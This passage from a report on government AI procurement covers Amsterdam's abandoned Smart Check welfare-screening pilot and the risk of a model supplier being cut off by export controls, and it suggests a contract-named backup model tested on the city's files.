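Amsterdam did set up such a test, for a system very similar to the fraud tool. The city developed an algorithm, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for closer review. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the developers found and corrected bias against people with a migration background in an early version. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, wrongly flagging more of them, and overall it did no better than caseworkers. The city ended the project after spending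 about €500,000, plus a smaller sum on consultants.

Amsterdam had built the system itself, so it had no supplier to negotiate with, and its caseworkers had never stopped doing the job themselves. It lost the money it had spent on development, but it never had to pay to keep a system it had already decided to abandon.

These cases are well known, and buyers probably let many other AI contracts lapse without announcing it. Chicago and New York, though, kept their systems despite years of published evidence against them, until new mayors took office. Officials seem to find it hard to admit that adopting a system was a mistake, so a city that wants an honest decision at renewal might assign it to someone who did not make the original decision.

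### When the supply stops

A buyer can also lose access to a system because of a government decision. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not allow them back until 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026). Presumably no customer could have prevented the withdrawal by negotiating harder.

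If the fraud tool had used one of those models to write its explanations, the benefits office would have had no explanations for 19 days, long enough for its investigators to open about 110 files. The notice terms in GSA's clause would have helped very little, because the developer may have had hardly any notice itself.

The product company could have switched to another developer's model the same day, but the explanations would have come from a model nobody had tested on the city's files. The city can prepare by asking the supplier to name a second model in the contract and running the same 200 test files through it before launch. At ten minutes a file, the check takes about 33 hours. If the second model fails, the investigators can work without a supplier by reading the whole file themselves until the first model is available again, though this is slow.
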